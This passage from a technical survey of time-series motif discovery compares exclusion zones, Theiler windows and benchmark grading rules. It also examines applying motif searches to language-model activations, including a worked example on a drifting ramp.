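Most later work uses a fixed exclusion zone, which rules out every match within a certain lag, regardless of the windows in between. The definition of the pair motif requires a minimum gap $w$ but doesn't set its value. Bagnall and colleagues allow no overlap at all, though they acknowledge that other definitions exist. Schäfer and Leser count two windows as overlapping only if they share at least half their steps, and Ceccarello and colleagues use the same limit. STUMPY's default exclusion zone is a quarter of the window length.

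For 32-step windows, these rules have the following effect.

| Rule | Smallest lag allowed | Steps shared at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| Excursion rule | 2 | 30 |
| Quarter of a window (STUMPY) | 9 | 23 |
| Half a window (Schäfer and Leser; Ceccarello and colleagues) | 17 | 15 |
| No overlap (Bagnall and colleagues) | 32 | 0 |

For a window of length $m = 32$, the quarter-window and half-window rules allow lags starting at 9 and 17, respectively, because they also exclude the boundary lags of 8 and 16. A minimum gap $w$, by contrast, allows the lag $w$ itself. STUMPY's source code sets every value within the zone's width on either side of a position, including both endpoints, to one that the search cannot select. If $m/4$ is not a whole number, the library rounds it up.

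An example in the documentation confirms this. The series is 584, −11, 23, 79, 1001, 0, −19, and the window length is 3, so the zone is one step wide. The second window (−11, 23, 79) and the third (23, 79, 1001) both rise, and their z-normalised distance is only 0.57. But they are one step apart, exactly the width of the zone, so STUMPY excludes this match. It instead matches the second window with the fourth, at a distance of 2.69, and the third with the first, at 3.00.

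Defaults differ between libraries. The Python library behind tslearn's *Matrix Profile* also uses a quarter of a window on each side, and can run STUMPY as its backend. In R, the default for tsmp's *stomp_par* is half a window. With 32-token windows, a repeat 12 tokens away can therefore be a window's nearest neighbour in STUMPY but not in tsmp. According to STUMPY's documentation, the matrix profile algorithm STAMP used half a window and its successor STOMP used a quarter. The Rust library anomstream-core excludes only lags smaller than the zone width, so it allows a match at exactly that lag.

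A difference of one step at the boundary of the exclusion zone can matter, because in a smooth sequence the closest admissible window is often the first one outside the zone. If many windows have their nearest neighbour at exactly that lag, the zone is probably too narrow.

Later authors have also rewritten the 2002 definition to use overlap. The TSMD documentation defines the top K-Motif as the window with the most "non-overlapping matches" and omits the excursion rule. This wording can mean that no match overlaps the centre, or that no two matches overlap each other. In the earlier example of a pattern that occurs five times and matches at seven offsets, the count for one window would be 28 on the first reading and 4 on the second. Schäfer and Leser's K-Motif formula only prevents members from overlapping the centre, but they add that members must not overlap one another either. Anyone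 who reports a K-Motif count should therefore also state the overlap rule used.

### Which windows have to be kept apart

Which windows an exclusion zone separates matters more than its width. To count a distant repeat only once, a search has to keep the matches apart from one another as well as from the query window.

Schäfer and Leser point out that the original definitions of K-Motifs, latent motifs and VALMOD sets don't specify whether members of a motif set may overlap, and that the reference program for K-Motifs returns overlapping members. A set from such a program may be large because the pattern is common, or only because it is smooth.

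The same problem affects matrix profiles that store several neighbours for each window. In *Finding the top-k motif (similar subsequence) of a given subsequence in T*, a thread on STUMPY's discussion forum, the user cyuab asked how to find the windows most similar to a given one. According to the reply, the exclusion zone usually covers only the area near the original window, and the developers preferred speed to making assumptions about overlap for the user. If one repeat is noticeably more similar to the window than the rest, its shifted copies can fill all the places for neighbours.

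STUMPY's separate function for finding every match of a window does keep the matches apart. According to STUMPY's source code, the function takes the closest match, excludes the zone around it, then repeats this with the remaining matches. In the example with seven offsets, it would return each of the four repeats once, at the best-fitting offset. It would count a repeat twice only if windows more than a quarter of a window length from the best offset still matched.

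Bagnall and colleagues exclude overlapping matches after the search. In their condense step, they first reduce each unbroken run of matching windows to its best member. They then find any remaining pairs more than $2r$ apart and, from each pair, remove the window that is more than $2r$ from the most other members.

A run can be any length, so the condense step handles very smooth patterns better than a narrow zone does. Its weakness is similar to the excursion rule's. If one window in the middle of a run falls just outside the threshold, the run splits in two and the repeat counts twice. The paper's printed pseudocode also conflicts with the condense step, because it goes through the windows in time order and, as soon as it accepts one, excludes everything that overlaps it. Read literally, it keeps the first acceptable window of each run and leaves the condense step no runs to shorten. In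 the seven-offset example, that window starts three steps too early.

The same paper's Set Finder method counts every match that does not overlap the window in question, without a condense step. This gives 28 matches in the example.

A ranked list can still show one pattern as several motifs, even with a zone between matches or a condense step. To prevent this, the area around occurrences of earlier motifs must be excluded from the search for new ones. Before STUMPY looks for the centre of the next motif, it excludes the zone around every occurrence it has already returned. Whether that is enough depends on how much longer the pattern is than the window. In the earlier example of a 50-step pattern and 32-step windows, a zone of a quarter of a window still allows three separate motifs, starting 0, 9 and 18 steps into the pattern. A zone of half a window allows up to two, and allowing no overlap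 leaves only one.

STUMPY's default settings can produce duplicates for another reason. The function returns at most ten occurrences per motif, including the centre, and excludes only the areas around those. If a pattern occurs 30 times, the other 20 remain available, and one of them can become the centre of a second motif that repeats the same pattern. Raising the limit before searching for several motifs can help prevent this when a pattern is expected to be common.

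A cruder approach is to sample windows at a stride, considering only those that start at every $s$-th position. A long enough stride removes all three kinds of overcounting, because it excludes the shifted copies from the search. However, it also leaves most genuine repeats misaligned, because two occurrences of a pattern have the same position relative to the sampled windows only if the lag between them is a multiple of $s$, which happens by chance once in $s$ times.

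Misalignment is most harmful when the stride is long enough to be useful. In the sequence of smooth bumps, the autocorrelation falls to about 0.1 after 15 steps, so a stride of 15 makes neighbouring windows nearly unrelated. But an exact repeat can then be up to 7 steps out of line with the nearest sampled window, which raises its plain distance from 0 to about 5, compared with 8 for unrelated windows. In text, windows could instead start at each line break or sentence boundary. This keeps repeats aligned if the patterns begin there, but one would have to know that in advance.

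| Rule | Ignores a window's own neighbours | Counts a distant repeat once | Lists a pattern once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excursion rule | Unless the distance rises above $R$ and falls back | No | No |
| Zone around the searched window | If wide enough | No | No |
| Zone between all members of a set | If wide enough | If wide enough | No |
| Zone between all windows in a list | If wide enough | If wide enough | If at least as wide as the pattern's extra length |
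| Condense step | Within a set | Unless the run has a gap | No |
| Stride | If long enough | If long enough | If longer than the pattern's extra length |

The "extra length" is the number of steps by which the pattern is longer than the window, or 18 in the example.

### Setting the gap from the correlation time

Exclusion zones are usually set as a fraction of the window length, but neighbouring windows resemble each other because of autocorrelation, which does not depend on window length. The table gives the typical plain distance to the first window outside each zone, for 32-step windows in the same two sequences as before. For comparison, unrelated windows are 8 apart.

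| Zone | First allowed lag | Smooth bumps | Slow wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a window | 9 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Half a window | 17 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| No overlap | 32 | 8.0 | 4.2 |

An exclusion zone of half a window is more than enough for the bumps but too short for the slow wandering. There, even windows that share no steps differ only about half as much as unrelated ones, and the autocorrelation takes about 230 steps to fall to 0.1.

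Physicists studying chaotic systems met the same problem in the 1980s when they tried to estimate a system's dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities that drive it, from one recorded series. The standard method turns the series into short windows, counts the pairs of windows closer than some distance $r$, and measures how quickly this count falls as $r$ shrinks. Theiler (1990), in *Estimating the Fractal Dimension of Chaotic Time Series*, explains that when the autocorrelation lasts much longer than one step, windows close together in time add extra pairs to the count, which can lead to a spurious estimate of the dimension.

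Theiler's solution, first proposed in 1986, is to count only pairs that are at least $W$ steps apart:

$$C(W, N, r) = \frac{2}{(N-W)(N-W+1)} \, \#\{(i,j) : j - i \ge W,\ d(i,j) \le r\},$$

where $N$ is the number of windows and $\#$ stands for the number of pairs. This gap is now called the Theiler window. With $W = 1$, the formula leaves out only the match of each window with itself.

This is formally the same rule as the minimum gap in the definition of a pair motif, so it prevents the same overcounting as any other zone around the searched window. The fraction in front is one over the number of admissible pairs. The difference is in how the width is chosen. Theiler recommends avoiding pairs closer together than the autocorrelation time, which is the sum of the autocorrelation over all lags. This is about 9 steps for the bumps and 100 for the slow wandering. At those lags, the typical distances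 are 6.0 and 6.4, so the rule treats the two sequences about equally. Doubling the gap raises the distances to 7.8 and 7.4.

A larger $W$ is safer, because autocorrelation measures only linear dependence and can miss other relationships between nearby values. A more direct method is to plot the typical distance between windows against the lag and set $W$ to the lag at which the curve levels off. This method also measures the same distance that the search will use.

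A large gap removes few pairs if the sequence is long. For 4,000 windows, $W = 100$ removes 4.9% of all pairs and $W = 200$ removes 9.7%. Theiler compares this with sampling the series less often, which also reduces the correlation between successive points but throws away data. A stride does the same, and taking every 15th of the 4,000 windows would leave about 36,000 of the 8 million pairs.

But some sequences have no suitable $W$. In 1/f noise, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones at every scale, so the autocorrelation time grows with the length of the recording. Theiler (1991) notes in *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise* that the rule then excludes every pair, which indicates that more data are needed.

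Some read-outs of a language model come close to this. The slowest direction found in the exploratory experiment on Gemma 2 2B had a timescale of 492 tokens, in documents of 1,024 tokens. With 32-token windows, a minimum gap of 492 tokens would leave about a quarter of the pairs in a document, and twice that gap would leave 45 pairs out of nearly 500,000. Searching for repeats within one document would make little sense for such a read-out.

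A long correlation time does not always require a wide gap, though. The earlier example of a steady level plus noise needs no gap after z-normalising. One should therefore measure the correlation after removing whatever does not affect the distance.

An analysis that uses a "Theiler window" may still include pairs of nearby times. *Combining Machine Learning with Recurrence Analysis for resonance detection* (2024) uses a recurrence matrix, a table that marks every pair of times at which a system was in nearly the same state. Its Theiler window clears only the main diagonal, where each time is compared with itself. The paper mentions a wider band as an option but does not use it.

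### What a wide zone loses

A fixed exclusion zone does not distinguish a shifted copy from a pattern that recurs after a few steps. Such short spacings are common in text, for example in lists, tables and lines of code. In a text with 100 lines of 12 tokens each, the idealised character count repeats exactly every 12 steps. The windows are 32 tokens long, and no two members of a motif set may lie within each other's zone.

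| Zone | Occurrences a set can contain | Lines between occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a window | 98 | 1 |
| Half a window | 49 | 2 |
| No overlap | 33 | 3 |

The wider zones make a pattern that occurs on every line seem to occur only on every second or third line. Either zone would completely hide a pattern that occurs only twice, 12 tokens apart.

This also limits the earlier suggestion of setting $k$ to the number of line breaks when searching for a k-Motiflet. Thirty lines of 12 tokens make a 360-token text, which has room for at most 20 windows of 32 tokens under Schäfer and Leser's half-window rule. Finding a set of 30 would require shorter windows. With 8-token windows, the rule allows any lag of 5 or more, so every line can contribute an occurrence.

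If the longer window is necessary, one can narrow the exclusion zone instead. In this example, the autocorrelation falls from 0.54 at lag 1 to 0.16 at lag 2 and is negative at lag 3, so a minimum gap of 3 tokens removes the trivial matches and keeps every line. The excursion rule would also keep every line, because the distance rises in the middle of each line and returns to zero at the same point in the next one.

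A similarly small gap could be enough for most sparse autoencoder features. For a feature active on 5% of tokens, in runs that last 1.8 tokens on average and stop at random, the autocorrelation falls to about 0.07 by lag 3. A half-window zone would exclude another 14 lags on each side of a 32-token window, where matches are no more likely to be trivial than elsewhere in the text.

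## What have tests on known patterns shown?

Comparing motif definitions requires sequences in which the repeats are already known. It also requires a rule for how much a returned window must overlap a known repeat to count as a match, because a search rarely returns a window that starts at exactly the labelled step. Different tests have used different overlap rules.

### When a found window counts as correct

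Bagnall and colleagues accept a window if it starts within half a window length of a planted shape. Schäfer and Leser accept any overlap with a true occurrence. Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Motif Sets in Time Series*, divide the number of steps shared by the found and true stretches by the number covered by at least one of them, and require this ratio to exceed 0.5. For two windows of length $m$ that start $k$ steps apart, the ratio is $(m-k)/(m+k)$, so $k$ must be less than $m/3$.

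| Rule | Largest error in the start of a 32-step window |
|---|---|
| Any overlap (Schäfer and Leser) | 31 |
| Start within half a window (Bagnall and colleagues) | 16 |
| Shared steps more than half of all steps covered (Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues) | 10 |

A randomly placed window is more likely to satisfy these rules when the pattern fills more of the series. Guerrini and colleagues built a benchmark from 569 labelled real series, and TSMD lists the share of each collection that consists of motifs, which is 99% for the heartbeat recordings in mitdb and 8% for the household electricity readings in REFIT. If copies of one pattern follow each other without gaps, every window starts within half a window of the start of some copy, so the half-window rule accepts any randomly placed window. The strictest of the three rules still accepts a random window two times in three. The character count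 in wrapped text fills an activation sequence in the same way, so a high hit rate there would be weak evidence that a search works.

A grading rule must also specify how to count several windows that land on the same occurrence. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues propose a measure called PROM, which assigns each true occurrence to the found window that overlaps it most. It then pairs the found sets with the true sets, one to one, so that as many windows as possible match. Precision ($P$) is the share of returned windows that are correct, recall ($R$) is the share of true occurrences found, and the F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$.

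PROM therefore penalises the kinds of overcounting described earlier. If a search returns all 35 windows for the 50-step pattern, which occurs five times and matches at seven offsets each time, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.14 and its F1 score is 0.25. An older measure, which adds up the overlaps, would raise the search's score for these duplicates, and the score could exceed 1. PROM also penalises a ranked list that splits four copies of a pattern into two pairs. Only one pair can be matched with the true set, so recall is 0.5.

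The choice of measure can change which method looks best. For the harder of their two synthetic tests, Bagnall and colleagues used a score that sums the errors in starting position and adds one window length for every missed or extra window. When Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues applied this score to their own results, it agreed more closely with precision than with F1. One result that had missed most of the true occurrences ranked 473rd out of 2,200 under this score, compared with 1,703rd under F1.

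Some tests compare a program's results with those of an exhaustive search instead of with known patterns. Ranade reports that PANACHE recovered all of the top 20 motifs in 17 test configurations, judged against an exhaustive search that used the same definition and exclusion zone. This is a good test of a fast algorithm, but if the exhaustive search lists one pattern three times under that definition, a program with a perfect score will too.

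### Growing sets from pairs or counting matches

Bagnall and colleagues compared building a motif set around the closest pair with looking for the window that has the most matches. Their Scan MK program takes the closest pair, adds every window within $2r$ of both members, and condenses the result. Set Finder counts the matches within $r$ of every window, as in the K-Motif definition. A third program, Cluster MK, repeatedly merges the two closest windows or groups into their average.

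One test compared three algorithms, Scan MK, Cluster MK and Set Finder, on 1,000 series of white noise, each with three to five copies of one 29-step shape added. Set Finder found significantly more of the copies than Scan MK for $r$ between 10 and 20, and it was the most precise of the three for $r$ between 16 and 25. Cluster MK found the most copies for $r$ between 9 and 15, but its performance dropped quickly outside that range.

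This test was lenient in two ways. Several windows on the same copy could each count as correct, which helps Set Finder because it does not keep its matches apart. The researchers also pooled all the sets that a program returned, so splitting one pattern into several sets did not lower a program's score. The second test used 100 series with two different shapes each and was not lenient in either way. Set Finder still did significantly better than Scan MK for $r$ between 11 and 15, so counting matches directly seems to be a real advantage, at least for patterns in white noise.

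All three programs did best with $r$ near half the window length, or about 14.5, which the researchers recommend for noisy data. This value is presumably a squared z-normalised distance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.75. Using it as an ordinary distance would make the search useless. Two 29-step windows can be at most 10.8 apart after z-normalising, so every pair would match. Without z-normalising, two stretches of pure noise would typically be 7.6 apart and would also match.

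The researchers used a much smaller radius for the electricity readings, and Set Finder returned two sets. The larger set contained every hour in which all four readings were zero. The other contained every use of the washing machine and nothing else. Set Finder missed the dishwasher and the oven, so it found only 21% of all appliance use. Scan MK's first three sets were the idle-house sets described earlier. Its fourth and fifth sets together contained 56% of the dishwasher's uses, and its sixth contained two uses of the oven.

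This was an illustration on one household's profile, not a scored comparison, but it shows the effect of a frequency count on a mostly inactive series. Sparse autoencoder features are also mostly inactive, so if a search on plain distances keeps windows without any activity, those windows will probably form the largest set.

### k-Motiflets against fixed radii

Schäfer and Leser compared their approximate k-Motiflet search with four programs that take a radius as input: two K-Motif searches (EMMA and Set Finder), a latent motif search, and VALMOD.

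One comparison on six real series plotted the largest distance within each returned set against the size of the set. k-Motiflets returned the tightest set at every size, which its definition nearly guarantees. The result shows that the approximation works well and that the other programs miss tighter sets, but it is not evidence that tighter sets are more meaningful.

The comparison on the pop song is more informative. The series is one channel of a standard audio representation of Vanilla Ice's *Ice Ice Baby*, which is 231 seconds long and in which a riff occurs 20 times, in five blocks of four. Given $k = 20$ and a window of 3.6 seconds, the k-Motiflet search found all 20 occurrences. The researchers then gave the other programs a radius calculated from that set, but those programs returned sets that mixed the riff with other passages. When the radius was 10% larger, the motif covered the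 whole song, and when it was 10% smaller, many of the occurrences disappeared.

A 10% change in the radius changes the required correlation only slightly, and nobody could choose a radius that precisely by looking at the data. If the original radius required a correlation of 0.80, a 10% larger one would require 0.76 and a 10% smaller one 0.84.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers gave the k-Motiflet search the exact number of repeats and did not vary it. Still, a 10% error in $k$ should do less damage. The search would leave out two riffs or add two wrong windows, so recall or precision would fall to about 90% if the rest of the set stayed the same. That supports searching by $k$ if one can roughly guess the number of repeats.

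They call their labels for the real recordings a "silver standard" because the published descriptions of the data mention motifs without marking where they occur. They let their own program choose the window length and $k$, checked that the results fitted the descriptions, and graded the other programs against those results. This favours the program that produced the labels. Even so, Set Finder and the latent motif search also found all 16 heartbeats in the electrocardiogram when given the right radius.

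For the best-controlled test in the k-Motiflets paper, the researchers planted five to ten copies of a bell shape, each 500 steps long, in each of 25 real series. They gave each program either the true number of copies or the true radius. k-Motiflets reached 100% precision on 22 of the 25 series, while the two best rivals, Set Finder and EMMA, had a median precision of about 75%. The researchers attribute the difference to the rivals' use of a ball centred on one of the windows, which needs a larger radius and so lets in windows that do not belong.

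In the three failures, the series already contained a natural pattern with at least as many copies as the planted one, and those copies were more alike. The search returned the natural pattern and lost points for it. Grading by planted patterns has this problem whenever the background has its own structure, as language model activations do. PROM lets users choose not to penalise such extra sets.

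### A benchmark made from real recordings

Planting patterns in a random background has the opposite problem, because it can make the task too easy. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues inserted two to eight short recordings into each of 20 random walks. They ran a statistical test that recognises random walks and reported everything else as a motif. This method never compares one window with another, so it cannot detect repetition, but its average F1 score was 0.98. They list Bagnall and colleagues' test among those with this weakness. That test used a background of white noise instead of a random walk, but a program that only detected departures from noise might also have done well on its one-shape series.

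Their alternative, TSMD-Bench, builds each series by joining short labelled recordings from a classification dataset end to end, with no artificial background. Some classes occur several times in a series, and these are the motifs to find. A recording from a class that occurs only once separates each motif occurrence from the next, as in ACAFBDAEB, where A and B are the motifs. Without these separators, A might happen to precede B twice, making AB a longer, unlabelled repeat.

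The benchmark has 14 datasets with 200 test series each, and Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues ran 11 programs on all of them. LoCoMotif, which the same group developed, was significantly better than all the others, with an average rank close to 1. Three programs followed with average ranks around 3.5: STUMPY's motif-set function, k-Motiflets, and GV-RePair, which turns the series into symbols and looks for repeated strings. None of these three was significantly better than the programs below it. VALMOD ranked near the bottom.

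This ranking is only indirect evidence about definitions. Nine of the 14 datasets have several values per step, and most of the programs could use only one value per step. Three datasets have occurrences of varying length, which LoCoMotif can match by stretching or squeezing them in time, but most of the other programs cannot. LoCoMotif's ability to handle multiple values and varying lengths may account for much of its lead, and would also help with the uneven lines of wrapped text.

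Comparing Set Finder with STUMPY's function bears more directly on the question of definitions, because both use a radius but only STUMPY keeps matches apart. In the benchmark, Set Finder had relatively good recall but poor precision. Counting the same repeat at several offsets would produce this result under PROM, but nobody has tested whether that is the reason.

k-Motiflets also did less well here than in Schäfer and Leser's own tests. In TSMD-Bench the program had to choose $k$ from its elbow plot, with only an upper limit of twice the true value. In the test with planted bell shapes it had received the true $k$. Its near-perfect precision there may therefore depend on knowing the number of occurrences.

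All the programs in TSMD-Bench were given the typical length of the patterns and the largest number of motif sets that a series in each dataset could contain. The radius came from distances between labelled examples, and other settings came from 50 validation series per dataset. *Steering the LoCoMotif* (2025) goes further by turning facts about the true motif sets into constraints on the search, to find out how much such knowledge improves the result. Somebody searching a network's activations for an unknown computation would have none of this information. TSMD's *Motif Discovery in Practice* also notes that some methods favour the most frequent pattern and others the one with the most similar occurrences, so a benchmark's labels can suit one kind of method better than the other.

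### Recurring states in neural networks

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, look for recurring patterns in the activations themselves. They define a chunk as a ball around an average activation. If $h$ is the activation vector at one token, $C$ is a subset of the neurons, $\bar{h}_C$ is their average activity and $d$ is the length of the whole vector, the token belongs to the chunk if

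$$\frac{\lVert h_C - \bar{h}_C \rVert^2}{d} \le \Delta.$$

This is in effect a latent motif one token long, with radius $\sqrt{d\Delta}$, because the centre need not be an activation that ever occurred.

The main method starts from a known word. For "cheese", the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of every occurrence in a training text. They kept the neurons whose activity stayed within some tolerance of the average every time, and set $\Delta$ to the largest deviation. They tried 40 tolerances and kept the one that best separated "cheese" from everything else. In Llama-3-8B, the resulting balls detected "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in new text with many true positives and few false positives at every layer. The balls generally did better than the most relevant features of a sparse autoencoder.

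Detection succeeds trivially in the earliest layer, because a token's embedding is the same wherever it occurs. In later layers, detection worked better for words with a specific meaning than for prepositions, perhaps because the network represents a preposition differently in each context and no single ball can cover all the versions. Setting the chosen neurons to their "cheese" values made the model write about cheese, and setting them to zero could make it avoid the word. So these recurring states affect what the model writes, which similarity alone could not show.

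However, Wu and colleagues test each token's vector separately, and their definition has no minimum gap, so a state that stays in one ball for ten tokens counts as ten occurrences. Banning overlap would not help, because one-token windows never overlap. Excluding the adjacent token would still give five occurrences. The natural remedy is a version of the excursion rule that counts how often the sequence enters the ball, although a state that leaves the ball for a single token and returns would still count twice.

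The reported measures would not reveal the problem. Suppose a word ends at one token in every hundred, and the ball also includes the next token each time. The false positive rate is only about 1%, because the ball includes just one of the 99 tokens where no word ends, even though half of its detections are wrong.

When there is no known word to look for, the researchers learn a dictionary of 2,000 vectors per layer from the text of Jane Austen's *Emma* and assign each token to the most similar entry. This avoids the problem with clustering windows, because a value can't move from one position to another within a one-token window. But the method assigns every token to an entry, however poor the match. In the tenth layer, the cosine similarity between an activation and its best entry was typically about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, so many of these recurrences are loose matches.

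The researchers also tested longer patterns in small recurrent networks, which have 12 neurons and process artificial strings. One network learned to predict strings in which ABCD recurs among random letters. The researchers averaged its activations over the four steps of ABCD to make a template, slid the template along new sequences, and counted the places where the deviation was small. The count matched the true number of ABCDs. Shifting the template by one step aligns the state for A with the very different state for B, so neighbouring windows don't match and the search needs no exclusion zone. The test shows that a four-step pattern in the input leaves a recognisable four-step pattern in the activations, at least in a tiny network and when the pattern is known in advance.

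Another of their methods finds such patterns without a template. It turns each state into a string of symbols and repeatedly merges neighbouring states that often occur together, much as tokenisers build words from letters. It never merges the most frequent state, which the researchers treat as background. A similar rule would have removed the idle hours from the electricity data. But in a network, it may remove only part of the background. In their sample table for a network that read ABCD among a constant run of Es, 12 of the 16 listed states belonged to E, and the rule excludes only one state.

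### Recurrence plots of a reasoning model

A recurrence plot is a picture of a recurrence matrix, with a mark for each pair of similar states. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made such plots for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They compared the activations at every pair of generated tokens by cosine distance and marked the closest 3% or 5% of pairs.

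Motifs appear in these plots as diagonal lines. If tokens 100 to 110 resemble tokens 400 to 410 in order, the marks form a line of 11 points at a lag of 300. In the first layer, Jaca and colleagues saw mostly isolated points, which would be expected if the matches came from individual repeated tokens. The last layer had many short diagonal lines of varying length. Some plots also had stripes or grids, and the corresponding outputs were lists of suggestions or other text with a repeated template. This was an informal check by eye, but it confirms that regular formatting produces regular repeats in the activations.

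The plots also had solid blocks along the main diagonal, which are trivial matches in motif terms. These blocks appeared where the model's state stayed in one region for a while before jumping to another, often when the topic changed.

Trivial matches between nearby tokens could take up many of the marks in a recurrence plot, because the share of marked pairs is fixed in advance. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million points in its plot, and a rate of 3% marks 30,000 of them. If the state stayed in one region for 30 tokens at a time, and every pair of tokens within such a stretch were marked, the resulting blocks would contain $1{,}000 \times 30 = 30{,}000$ points, leaving no marks for real repeats. A fixed rate also gives white noise as many marks as any other series of the same length, so only the arrangement of the marks is informative.

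The same concern applies to the paper's dimension estimates, because the formula has no Theiler window to exclude neighbouring tokens. Some of the low-dimensional structure that Jaca and colleagues report in the last layer may therefore come from persistence within a topic.

The researchers also found single-token distances noisy. In a separate experiment, they changed the input embeddings very slightly and compared the activations of the two resulting runs. In about 90% of pairs, the runs produced identical tokens for a while, then separated abruptly at the first token that differed. The distance between individual activations often had little relation to how much the two texts differed in meaning. The researchers' explanation is that the model's next step depends on all the tokens in its context, so one token's activation is only part of the model's state. Another possible reason, suggested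 by earlier measurements, is that activations near the end of a network mainly encode the next token. This is a weakness of one-token motifs in general, including chunks.

Jaca and colleagues therefore compared the runs over windows of 16 tokens, with similar results for 8 and 32. For cosine distance, one option was to average the vectors in each window before comparing them. In a search for repeats within one text, averaging would make neighbouring windows similar through overlap alone, which a step-by-step comparison would not. Two averages taken one token apart share 15 of their 16 vectors, so their correlation is about 0.94 even if the activations are unrelated from one token to the next. A motif search on 16-token averages would need a gap of at least 16 tokens between the starts of matching windows for any read-out, however fast it changes.

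## What does each definition return on a slowly drifting sequence?

The simplest drifting sequence is a ramp, $x(t) = a\,t$, which rises by $a$ at every step. It never takes the same value twice, so it contains no repeats, and every match a search finds in it is false. A ramp is also a fair model of slow change in general, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. In a language model, slow change is more likely in the deeper layers, where Cagnetta and Acevedo found that autocorrelation decays more slowly.

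The ramp used here is an invented example with 1,015 steps, which gives 1,000 windows of $m = 16$ steps. Its figures are calculated from the definitions, not measured on a network or taken from published results.

### How many false matches a ramp contains

Two windows of the ramp that start $k$ steps apart differ by $ak$ at each of their $m$ positions. Their plain Euclidean distance is therefore

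$$d = a\,k\,\sqrt{m}.$$

With a slope of $a = 0.02$, the distance between two windows grows by 0.08 for every step of lag. If the matching radius is 2.1, windows up to 26 steps apart match, so a window in the middle of the ramp has 52 matches, 26 on each side. With a steeper slope of $a = 0.1$, only windows up to 5 steps apart match, so the same window has 10 matches.

The table shows how many of these matches remain under each exclusion rule. The exclusion zones separate the matches from one another and from the original window.

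| Rule | Smallest lag allowed | False matches, $a = 0.02$ | False matches, $a = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 52 | 10 |
| Quarter of a window | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Half a window | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| No overlap | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Excursion rule | set by the data | 0 | 0 |

With a quarter-window zone, for example, the matches on the gentle ramp are at lags 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 on each side. If the zone applied only around the original window, 44 matches would remain.

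A zone removes every false match only if it is wider than the distance over which the ramp still matches itself. For the gentle ramp, this requires a minimum gap of 27 steps, which is longer than the window. Halving the slope doubles that distance, so slower drift produces more false matches, and no fixed fraction of the window length works for every slope. According to *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026), researchers typically set the width of a Theiler window to the embedding delay, the spacing between the values in a window. Here the values are consecutive, so the delay is 1, the smallest allowed lag would be 2, and 26 false matches would remain.

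The excursion rule of Lin and colleagues does best. It counts two windows as a match only if some window between them is outside the radius. On a ramp, the distance from the first window keeps growing, so every window between two matching ones is also inside the radius, and the rule counts no matches.

This perfect score depends on the drift continuing in one direction. Suppose the ramp rises for 200 steps at 0.02 per step and then falls at the same rate. A window on the way up has a counterpart on the way down with the same average level. Their slopes are opposite, but so gentle that the distance between the two windows is only 0.74. The windows near the top are far outside the radius, so the excursion rule accepts this match. It also accepts the 24 windows on each side of the counterpart, which raises the number of false matches from 0 to 49.

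Noise can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If every value of the gentle ramp has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical distance passes the radius of 2.1 at a lag of about 22. Around that lag, the distance can rise above the radius and drop back by chance, and each return counts as a genuine match.

### Pair motifs and ranked lists

The closest admissible pair of windows on a ramp is always as close together in time as the exclusion zone allows. With a quarter-window zone, the smallest distance on the gentle ramp is $0.02 \times 5 \times 4 = 0.40$, and all 995 pairs of windows five steps apart share it. A program that returns tied pairs in order of appearance would report the first and sixth windows.

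Real drift is never perfectly even, so some pairs are closer together than others. If the slope falls to 0.01 for a while, pairs in that stretch are 0.20 apart instead of 0.40, and the search returns one of them. The pair motif therefore falls where the sequence changes most slowly, which in a network's activations could be a long stretch of text in which little happens.

Mueen and colleagues use a definition that lets the user choose the minimum gap $w$, and on a ramp the smallest distance is proportional to $w$. Widening the gap from 5 to 9 steps raises the distance of the pair motif from 0.40 to 0.72, and requiring no overlap raises it to 1.28. The search still returns a meaningless pair in each case.

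Drift also makes real repeats hard to find with plain distance. If a pattern is added to the gentle ramp and recurs exactly 300 steps later, the second copy is 6 units higher, so the distance between the two copies is 24. Any two windows fewer than 300 steps apart on a featureless part of the ramp have a smaller distance between them.

A ranked list of motifs fills up with pairs from the edge of the zone:

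- If the list ranks all pairs by distance, 995 of them tie for first place.
- If no window may appear twice, the list starts with windows 1 and 6, then 2 and 7, and so on. The first ten entries cover only the first 20 windows.
- If all windows in the list must start more than half a window apart, the ramp still provides 56 entries, each at a distance of 0.72.

The strictest rule therefore removes the duplicates but keeps the false motifs. It spreads these motifs evenly over the sequence, which may make them look more convincing than a cluster of overlapping pairs.

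### Motif sets

Definitions of motif sets differ in how they group windows, but the difference hardly matters on a ramp. The table gives the number of windows in the largest set on the gentle ramp at a radius of 2.1, using plain distance and keeping all members apart. The K-Motif count uses a fixed zone instead of the excursion rule.

| Definition | Quarter of a window | Half a window | No overlap |
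|---|---|---|---|
| K-Motif | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Latent motif | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| VALMOD set | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Range motif, loose reading | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Range motif, strict reading | none | none | none |
| k-Motiflet | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |

Viewed as points, the windows of a ramp are equally spaced along a straight line, so a set within a given radius is a piece of that line. Latent motifs and range motifs are therefore the same size here, although they need quite different radii for noisy copies of a pattern.

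After finding one set, the K-Motif search places the next centre more than twice the radius away, which on the gentle ramp means at least 53 steps later. With a quarter-window exclusion zone, the search returns 18 consecutive motifs of 11 windows each, followed by a smaller one. The $2R$ rule keeps the sets separate, but the definition does not require them to be different patterns.

VALMOD makes this problem worse by adapting the radius to the distance between the closest pair. On a ramp, that distance grows in proportion to the slope, so the radius does too. If the radius is three times the distance, then away from the ends of the ramp the set contains eight windows, counting those exactly at the radius, for any slope and any exclusion zone width. By contrast, a radius chosen in advance returns fewer false matches when the drift is faster.

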